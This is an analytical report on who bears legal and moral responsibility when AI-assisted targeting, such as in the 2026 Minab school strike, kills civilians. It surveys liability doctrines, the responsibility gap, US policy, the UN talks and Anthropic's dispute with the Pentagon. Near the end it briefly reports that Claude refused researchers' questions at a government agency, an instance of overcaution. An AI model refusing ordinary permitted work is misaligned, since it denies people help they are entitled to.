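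Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), argues that feeding a targeting platform outdated data is a failure to take feasible precautions. She says such platforms have functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If the version in use before the Minab strike had these functions, the case against the planners is stronger. But officials told Bloomberg that staff had expected a warning about outdated intelligence, and Palantir added a check for inconsistencies only after the strike. An investigator would have to find out which functions existed in February and whether anyone had switched them on.

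Under the protocol, an attacker must still meet its obligations when the defender fails to meet its own. A round-table paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021) separates the attacker's "active" precautions from the "passive" ones that a defender must take to protect its own civilians. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, suggested that Iran might have disguised civilian sites as targets, according to Mother Jones' *Palantir's co-founder thinks we should be less judgmental about that deadly Iran* (2026). He offered no evidence, and the UN mission found no military use of the school.

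### State responsibility

A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these two elements in 2001. Attribution is usually easy in a military strike, because a state answers for everything that members of its armed forces do in that capacity. A claimant does not have to identify which analyst, model or database caused the error. The strike is attributable to the state even if a private company trained the model, because soldiers used the model's output and launched the weapon.

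The second element is harder because states disagree about honest mistakes. Just Security describes the duty to attack only military objectives as objective, so an attack on a school breaches it whatever the attacker believed. The United States considers the duty met if the attacker held a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. Under the American view, a claimant has to prove that the belief was unreasonable. If the belief came from a model's score, proving this requires the model's test results, which the state holds and may classify.

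A state must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations by its forces. According to Just Security, this duty applies even if no violation has been confirmed and the government has not accepted responsibility.

Victims often have nowhere to bring a claim even when the law is on their side. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Foreign courts generally grant a state immunity for the acts of its armed forces, and American law bars most claims that arise from combat. Compensation therefore tends to depend on negotiation. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

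### War crimes and the mental element

A prosecutor has to prove much more against an individual. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. The accused must have acted with intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked either. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party, so the court could not try anyone over Minab unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case.

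Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the UN mission treated the repeated hits as evidence that the missiles were aimed at the school. But people who believed the building was a naval facility would have aimed at the same point, so the hits can show intent to strike the building without showing intent to strike a school.

Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness, consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime. Additional Protocol I refers to attacks made "wilfully", and in 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted this to include recklessness when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. The Rome Statute's general test is stricter. This difference explains much of the disagreement over Minab. Just Security, applying the Rome Statute, concludes that an error from an outdated database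 entry falls well short of a war crime. The UN mission found recklessness and called the strike a war crime.

Bo takes a position between the two. She says a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the failures at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to argue the targeting staff did not at least accept the risk. That conclusion does not necessarily follow for each person involved. An analyst who never opened the newer image may have been badly negligent, but did not consciously accept a risk of hitting a school.

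Evidence that officials were warned could close that gap for some of them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. If the sources are right, whoever received those warnings knew that some targets might be wrong. A prosecutor would still need to link that knowledge to a decision about this target. The UN mission also relied on public remarks in which President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed practices meant to limit civilian harm. Those remarks are evidence of a policy, but weak evidence of what a particular officer knew about the building that was hit.

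People carrying out an attack may also learn during it that they are hitting civilians. Just Security counts three impacts at the school, while Bloomberg's sources described two missiles, and asks whether anyone saw the result of the first before the next was fired. An officer who saw children in the ruins and let another missile be fired could not claim an honest mistake.

A learned model makes the mental element harder to prove because it gives the accused a reason to believe the target was lawful. An analyst who accepted a vehicle as a target can point to the model's score of 0.97, and few prosecutors could show that the analyst doubted it. But the score can also count against someone who knew it was unreliable. If a supervisor had read that a quarter of such flags were wrong and told the analysts to keep accepting them, the prosecutor would have evidence that the supervisor knowingly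 took a risk.

Liability can be easier to establish under national military law. Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a more realistic charge for Minab than a war crime. The prosecution must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that they intended to hit a civilian object. However, the charge does not apply to civilian intelligence analysts or elected officials, and it requires a failure that prosecutors can tie to one person. It therefore applies more readily to an officer who skipped a required check than to the officials who cut the staff who used to carry it out.

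### Command responsibility

Commanders can commit crimes directly, by ordering an unlawful attack, for example. Command responsibility is a separate rule that makes them liable for crimes committed by their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime covered by the statute;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
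- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or to have it investigated and punished;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

Just Security gives a narrower test, under which the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information. The statute applies that wording only to civilian superiors. For military commanders, "should have known" is enough, so conviction is somewhat easier than the Just Security analysis suggests.

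The rule would still probably not make a commander liable in most cases of machine error, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analyst made an honest mistake, there was no such crime. The software cannot count as the subordinate, because the statute covers only crimes by people. A commander who received monthly reports of false flags knew about errors, which is different from knowing about crimes. Those reports would be more useful in a dereliction case, or in showing that the commander was personally reckless in approving a strike.

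### Developers and suppliers

"Responsibility always remains with the military organization," said Louis Mosley, Palantir's head in Britain and Europe, as quoted in International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War, Speeding 'Kill Chain'*. This is a mostly accurate description of present law on strikes, though it is also convenient for the company.

The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. An engineer or executive could be charged with assisting a war crime, but the Rome Statute requires that the person acted for the purpose of facilitating it. For international tribunals applying customary law, it has been enough that the person knew the help would assist a crime. Someone who sells recognition software for ordinary military use will seldom meet either test. The prosecutor must also prove that someone committed the main crime, so if an analyst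 made an honest mistake and committed no crime, the engineer cannot be convicted of assisting one.

Civil claims face other obstacles. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and makers of the Aegis system, alleging among other things that the system was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims. It held that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom authorised force is directed, even by mistake. American courts have since disagreed about how far this rule protects contractors in other situations.

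*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a military helicopter, gives suppliers a second defence. A supplier can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The supplier of a learned model might struggle to show that the government approved the feature that failed, because the government may specify an accuracy target but does not specify the patterns that the model learns. The third condition gives suppliers a reason to report known weaknesses.

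The government has more options than the victims. It can sue for breach of contract or, if a supplier knowingly lied about test results to get paid, for fraud. It has little incentive to sue if the case would expose its own failures. Mother Jones reports that when Lonsdale was asked how technology companies should answer for mistakes, he said "maybe there should be some laws".

Proving which supplier was at fault is also difficult. If one company labelled the images, a second trained the model and a third set the display to hide low scores, each can blame the others, and a claimant may need all three to disclose trade secrets.

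### One strike under the existing rules

In an invented case, a recognition model labels a crane lorry "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.97. An analyst sees only the model's box on a week-old image and accepts the flag after 20 seconds. An optimiser ranks the lorry first among forty targets, and a commander approves the whole list in ten minutes, or 15 seconds per target. The strike kills the driver and four warehouse workers. Under the supplier's contract, the armed force is responsible for data quality. The model was well calibrated in tests elsewhere, but nobody tested it in this district, where only 85% of flags with that score are correct.

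| Who | Probable result | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Responsible on the objective view. On the American view, responsible if it was unreasonable to rely on a score that nobody had tested locally | Proof that staff had made every feasible check, which would help only on the American view |
| The analyst | No war crime, because the belief was honest. Dereliction only if the analyst skipped a check that duty required and time allowed | A message showing that the analyst recognised a crane lorry |
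| The commander | No command responsibility, because no subordinate committed a crime. Possible dereliction for approving the list so quickly | A test report, read before the strike, giving the local error rate |
| The supplier | Probably not liable to the victims | Proof that it knew of the fault and hid it, which could expose it to the government and perhaps to prosecutors |

The optimiser's ranking has little effect on anyone's liability. It brought the strike forward, but the lorry was on the list because it had been wrongly flagged as a rocket launcher. The priority staff set was reasonable for real rocket launchers. The ranking would matter more if the lorry had been struck only because a badly chosen target value lifted it above the cut-off.

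The disclaimer allocates risk between the supplier and the government. It does not bind the victims or a prosecutor, and it does not reduce the attacker's duty to verify. It could even harm the commander's defence, because it gave the force written notice that the supplier had not checked the data.

Suppose the commander had read a report giving the 85% figure, and all forty targets had similar scores. On average, about six would be wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all forty were right would be about 1 in 670. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew it was practically certain that the list would lead to attacks on civilian objects. The defence would answer that each target was probably military and that the crime concerns a particular attack. The argument appears untested in court. Recklessness would be easier to prove than knowledge, since the commander could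 have asked for all forty to be checked again.

### The responsibility gap

On the original facts, five people are dead and it is possible that nobody will be convicted of anything. Some philosophers argue that learning machines make such outcomes unavoidable. Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap*, a paper on learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. Together, their arguments run as follows:

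1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it (Sparrow).
2. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour well enough (Matthias).
3. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on its training and its surroundings, so its developers cannot fully foresee or control it.
4. A commander who sends out a weapon that chooses its own targets cannot foresee or control the choice either.
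5. The machine cannot be responsible, because nothing done to it would count as punishment.
6. Nobody can therefore fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and it is wrong to use it.

Sparrow's example is a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He compares using such weapons to using child soldiers, who have enough independence to act outside an officer's control but not enough to bear full responsibility.

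Premise 3 is weaker for the recognition models in this report's examples than for a machine that keeps learning during use. A model frozen after training normally gives the same image the same score every time, and an evaluator can measure how often it is wrong in stated conditions. Developers and commanders can therefore foresee that it will make mistakes, and roughly how many, but not which images it will get wrong.

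Premise 1 is also open to dispute. A bomb with a faulty fin can kill civilians even if its makers and users took every reasonable care. People usually regard such a death as a terrible accident and do not conclude that using bombs with fins is unjust. Sparrow can reply that a fin makes no choice. His argument then depends on a moral difference between selecting a target and malfunctioning, and that difference is doubtful when a model assigns a wrong label.

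### Replies to the argument

One reply is to reject premise 4. Commanders who deploy a system they cannot vouch for are responsible for taking that risk, just as drivers are if they don't know whether their brakes work. The drivers need not foresee which pedestrian they will hit. This reply is consistent with Article 57, under which ignorance of a system's error rate is a reason to check more. It works well for the untested model in the invented case, but less well if the commander had excellent evidence that only 1 flag in 1,000 was wrong and the lorry was one of those errors. The commander then did nothing unreasonable, and any remaining gap in responsibility is the same as when a well-made bomb misses because of a faulty fin.

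A second reply is that several people can share responsibility. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* describes agency in these systems as distributed between people and machines. Just Security says that targeting officers, lawyers and the approving commander at Central Command shared the duty to verify the Minab site, even though the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated entry. It adds that a lawyer reviewing a file based on that entry would not have found the error, which suggests a failure of the system more than of one person.

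Shared responsibility makes moral sense, but under criminal law different people's small faults cannot be added together. If a clerk, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander were each only slightly careless, a prosecutor cannot show that any of them was reckless. The organisation can still correct its procedures, discipline people in proportion to their fault and remove a commander who tolerated the conditions that allowed the carelessness.

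States can also accept liability without anyone being at fault, as they have for spacecraft. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, however careful the state was. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed under the convention, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million. *War Torts* (2016), by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, proposes that states should likewise be liable for serious violations caused by autonomous weapons, without proof that any individual acted wilfully.

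This would help victims most, because they would not have to identify the faulty component or the careless person. It would also give a state a financial reason to test its systems. It does not fully answer Sparrow, who wants someone to be responsible. A rich state might also treat compensation as a running cost. States would also have to agree to it, and few have shown interest in paying for lawful accidents in war.

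### Decision support and the excuse of ignorance

Premise 4 seems plainly false for a decision support system, because a person chooses to approve each strike. But that person may have had no way of knowing that the recommendation was wrong. The ICRC warns that a system which merges many steps into one output can leave its user to judge only whether to trust it. If the analyst could not reasonably have known that the supposed launcher was a lorry, the mistake excuses the analyst. The responsibility gap then arises because the person who approved the strike did not know the recommendation was wrong, whereas with an autonomous weapon it arises because nobody decided to strike that target.

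The replies apply to both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, but they assign responsibility to different people. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon and sets its limits bears most of the responsibility for taking the risk. With decision support, those who decided how much time, training and independent evidence reviewers would get also share that responsibility. State liability works the same way for both, since a victim's loss does not depend on whether a person approved the strike.

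Wood and colleagues warn against applying criticisms of one type of system to another without checking that they fit. In their view, software that nominates targets may let people offload the decision of who might live or die, and autonomous weapons are less likely to raise that problem. This is a useful correction to a debate that has concentrated on autonomous weapons. A commander who activates such a weapon knows that the machine will choose the target, but an analyst accepting the thirtieth nomination in an hour may not notice that the software has in effect made the choice.

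Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it, so machines might one day do it as well as people. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements. The dispute affects which systems a force may use, but not who can stand trial after a wrongful strike, because no court can punish software.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. In her analogy, this protects the system and those who built it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

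One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft.

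A later case offers a closer comparison with recognition software. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The software detected her several seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised the company's poor safety culture, but the driver was still partly to blame, as a person in a moral crumple zone can be.

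According to the responsibility-gap argument, nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrongful strike, while Elish predicts that someone will be blamed unfairly. Both can be true of one strike, if prosecutors find no crime and the force punishes an analyst to show that it has acted.

American cases give mixed support to Elish's prediction as applied to war. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, for the 2015 attack on the hospital in Afghanistan, but charged none with a crime. It disciplined nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike. Punishment in these cases was usually light or absent, and at least some of the blame fell on people above the lowest level.

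The early accounts of Minab show how blame can move towards analysts. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), unnamed former officers and people familiar with the campaign blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. This agrees with the public evidence about where the error began. But the same article reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. Blaming "humans" can also hide the difference between the people who read the images, one of whom noticed the school in 2019, and the officials who set the pace and cut the civilian-harm teams.

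Decision support is especially likely to create a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over, because every strike carries a named person's approval. With an autonomous weapon, the people likely to be blamed are the operator who activated it and the supervisor who failed to stop it in time. A fair inquiry would compare the blame each person receives with the control that person had.

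### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons without defining it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, neither of which requires a person to press a button at the last moment.

The first, tracking, requires the system, including its human users, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. If ambulances are a reason not to attack, the system's recommendation must change when an ambulance appears. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and what its effects may be, and to recognise that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

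An evaluator can test part of the tracking condition by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the final decision changes. In the invented case, the evaluator could replace the launcher in an image with a crane lorry, or add a clinic next door. A system that gives the lorry a score of 0.97 and shows the reviewer nothing else fails the first test. The Minab process failed in a similar way, because the building's change of use was visible from space but did not change the decision.

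To check tracing, the evaluator could ask the commander what the model's error rate is in the district, under what conditions it fails and what happens when the no-strike list is unavailable. If the commander cannot answer, the evaluator should look for someone else in the chain who can and who also accepts responsibility for the system's use. There may be no such person in the invented case, because the supplier understands the model but disclaims responsibility for the data, while the commander accepts responsibility for the strike but does not understand the model.

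The two conditions apply to decision support as well as to autonomous weapons. An autonomous defensive weapon could meet both if it fires at incoming missiles within tested limits set by an officer who understands them. Even if a person approves every strike, a decision-support system could fail both when that person has 15 seconds to decide and sees only the model's output.

The theory leaves open how reliably a system must respond to moral reasons, and whose reasons count when a commander cares more about speed and a lawyer cares more about verification. A force could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by training one officer, having that officer sign a form accepting responsibility, and changing nothing else. That would create a moral crumple zone in advance. To prevent this, the force would have to give the same officer the authority to suspend the system and the test results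 needed to know when to do so.

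## Rules on decision support and autonomous weapons

Most rules on military autonomy apply to weapons, and few cover software that proposes targets, so a force that lets an officer suspend a targeting system usually does so by choice.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) describes this as the first major update since 2012. Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The directive binds the armed services and the rest of the department, but Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not cover police, border agencies or the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the United States loses exclusive control of any autonomous weapon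 that leaves the country. Because the directive is departmental policy and not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

The directive requires semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association criticises both the 2012 and 2023 versions for not explaining that phrase. American diplomats defended its flexibility in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. They have a point, since a ship's crew under missile attack cannot exercise judgement in the same way as staff planning a strike for next week. But the standard has no measure, so an inspector can hardly identify a breach.

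The phrase also concerns design. A system that lets a reviewer study each target for ten minutes meets the requirement, even if the unit using it allows only 20 seconds. According to the Department of War's summary of the directive, people who authorise or operate these weapons have a separate duty to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. That duty applies to a rushed review, but it sets no minimum time either.

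The directive requires developers to check each weapon's hardware and software rigorously and to run realistic developmental and operational tests. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy and stay within the time and area its commander intended. The directive does not define "sufficient confidence" as an error rate or a number of trials, so evaluators have to choose their own.

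Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defences against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. To check compliance, an inspector would ask for both approvals or the waiver, and for a test report on the software version in use.

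### Software that shapes strikes without being a weapon

In a hypothetical headquarters, software scans images of 10,000 vehicles a day, nominates 200 of them as targets and proposes a weapon for each of the top 60. An officer approves 50 strikes, and aircraft drop guided bombs on the coordinates. Without the software, planners using the same images would have chosen only 12 of those 50 targets, so the software determined where the other 38 strikes landed.

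The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The natural reading is that this exclusion covers the targeting software. The bombs are at most semi-autonomous because the officer selected each target. Nothing in the headquarters therefore needs senior review, though the department's general guidance on testing AI still applies to the software.

A lawyer could argue that the software is part of a weapon system, since the Pentagon's dictionary defines that term to include a weapon's "related equipment". The argument is strongest when an approval sends the fire order straight to a launcher, as it does in the Army's version of Maven. If the argument succeeded, the directive's testing requirements would apply to the software, but the combined system would still be semi-autonomous and so exempt from senior review.

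If the force lets the software launch weapons at two of the 50 targets without human approval, the system becomes autonomous and needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. If the force instead retrains the recognition model, no senior official has to approve the change, even if the new version replaces most of the 50 targets.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two changes differently, because an officer who approves each strike can still refuse. But the department could also base review on the software's influence, for example by requiring senior approval for any program that changes more than a fifth of the targets a force attacks. An evaluator could measure this by having a second team plan the same day without the program and comparing the two target lists.

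### The 2026 revisions

Pentagon policy is moving towards more autonomy. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 has a new chapter on the future, which says the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the doctrine's plans because it describes only present systems.

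On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The update is meant to account for AI's fast-changing abilities, and the same memo calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by late November.

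The exclusion for systems that are not weapons and the list of exemptions are the first things to check when comparing a new version of the Pentagon's rules with the old one. If the Pentagon exempted supervised attacks on vehicles, many new weapons would not need senior review, even if the sentence on human judgement stayed the same.

### Action in Congress

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports to the defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to tell the committees when it waives Directive 3000.09. A defence secretary cannot cancel these requirements because they are set by statute.

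Neither duty covers the software in the hypothetical headquarters, because software that never needed approval cannot receive a waiver. The 2026 act also orders the department to set up a team to assess the AI models the department uses. That provision is broad enough to include a recognition model inside a decision support system, but assessing the model alone does not test the whole system. Committee staff could check the department's reporting against budget documents and ask about any weapon that appears in one but not the other.

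Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in 2026 to set firmer limits. The bill, which has not become law, would bar the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons.

The bill's rule on lethal force would be easier to check than the directive's standard, because an inspector could look for a named person's authorisation before each strike. But the headquarters in the example would pass, with 50 authorisations for 50 strikes. To cover the headquarters' software, legislators would have to regulate how people approve strikes. They could require a minimum review time, one source of evidence independent of the model, and logs showing that the force met both requirements.

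### The UN talks

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument and report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. They did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's work will bind states only if the parties adopt it as a protocol, and then only the states that accept the protocol.

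By 2025 the group's draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. On most readings, an officer's approval counts as intervention, so the draft does not cover software that only recommends targets. In September 2025, 42 states jointly declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

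The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. The vote was 152 to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2025 one. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a separate resolution on military AI, in which it asked for states' views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. This put decision support on the UN's agenda.

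More than 120 states, including Austria, Brazil, Costa Rica, Pakistan and the Philippines, want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Many favour a ban on those that nobody could use lawfully and limits on the rest. They argue that existing law was written for human decisions and leaves each state to judge how unpredictable a weapon may be. A common limit would also reassure each state that its rivals had accepted the same restraint.

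The United States, Russia, India and Israel have resisted a treaty, arguing variously that existing law is sufficient or that negotiations are premature. They point out that the law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon and that autonomy might make some attacks more precise. China has supported a ban, but it defines the banned category so narrowly that few real weapons would fall into it. For example, the weapon must be impossible to stop once it has started.

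On decision support, the states that rely on existing law have the stronger argument on one point. Attackers must verify their targets whether or not they use software, so existing law already applies to the invented headquarters, while the draft instrument would not. But existing law does not specify what checks a force must make before it trusts a model's output, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not settle that either.

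Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and on those designed or used to attack people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target and by the duration, area and scale of their use. For decision support systems it recommends safeguards instead of a ban. It wants the software to support human judgement without replacing it, and users to understand the system's limits and have the time and information to question its output.

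| Measure | Legal force | Does it cover software that only recommends? | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' draft under the 1980 convention | None unless adopted and accepted | No, if a person approves each target | Inspect software settings and engagement logs |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | Recommendations | Not directly | They create few duties to check |
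| US-led Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Voluntary, endorsed by more than 50 states | Yes | Compare each state's policies and test records with its promises |
| ICRC recommendations on decision support | Advice | Yes | Examine training, test results and time per decision |

Even a binding treaty would be difficult to verify. Operators can set some drones either to wait for human approval or to attack without it, so inspectors would learn little by counting them. They would need the settings and logs from each engagement, which states tend to keep secret. A treaty could require forces to preserve those records and give them to an agreed body after a suspected breach.

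### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

While governments argued over common rules, Anthropic tried to limit military use of its AI model Claude by contract. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the U.S. defence department asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

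On weapons, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued mainly that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare and that mistakes could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. In a statement quoted by NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said the two exceptions, on weapons and surveillance, "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

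The Pentagon's case was mainly about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the military must have access for every lawful purpose and that no company may hold a veto over its operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that a supplier could disable or alter a model during a war. He also said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. People could die if troops had to wait for an answer.

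Developers have the stronger argument about reliability, because they have tested their models and may know better than a buyer where they fail. The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should set limits, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and a military with eight AI suppliers could face eight different sets of limits. However, requiring that use be "lawful" does not establish whether a model is reliable enough for a task. The Pentagon could answer that its own testing establishes this, but its argument then depends on the quality of that testing.

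On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March the department formally applied the risk label under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

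The courts reached opposite results. The table draws on the California order and on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, which explains the later ruling.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
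| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism, which violated the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Missing procedure | Violated the company's right to due process | Harmless error |
| Result | For Anthropic, with a permanent injunction | For the government |

The courts disagreed largely because they applied different statutes. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit did not dispute the California court's view that the statute in the California case requires a bad motive. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges found no such requirement in the newer statute before them, but the dissenting judge did. The courts also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from largely the same record. The California judge gave weight to the government's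 continued pursuit of a contract. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

The judges also differed over how much influence a supplier has once its model is in use. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government dropped its claim to the contrary, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic had enough influence because it trained the model and could theoretically supply updates. The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. This seems to be the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the California record. That episode involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency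 to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, though contractors have to remove them only if a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

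### What supplier terms can and cannot enforce

A supplier's terms bind only those who agree to them, so the Pentagon can avoid a limit by choosing another company. A customer that accepts the terms may also be able to break them unnoticed. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If a military unit broke them, Anthropic might find out only from a leak or a news report. It could then sue or refuse to supply the next version, but it could not stop the use of the model already supplied.

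The two limits also did not restrict most targeting support. In the hypothetical headquarters, a language model could summarise the intelligence behind all 200 nominations without breaching a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare", because an officer approves each strike. The dispute was therefore never about whether Claude, which has run functions in Maven, could help people choose targets.

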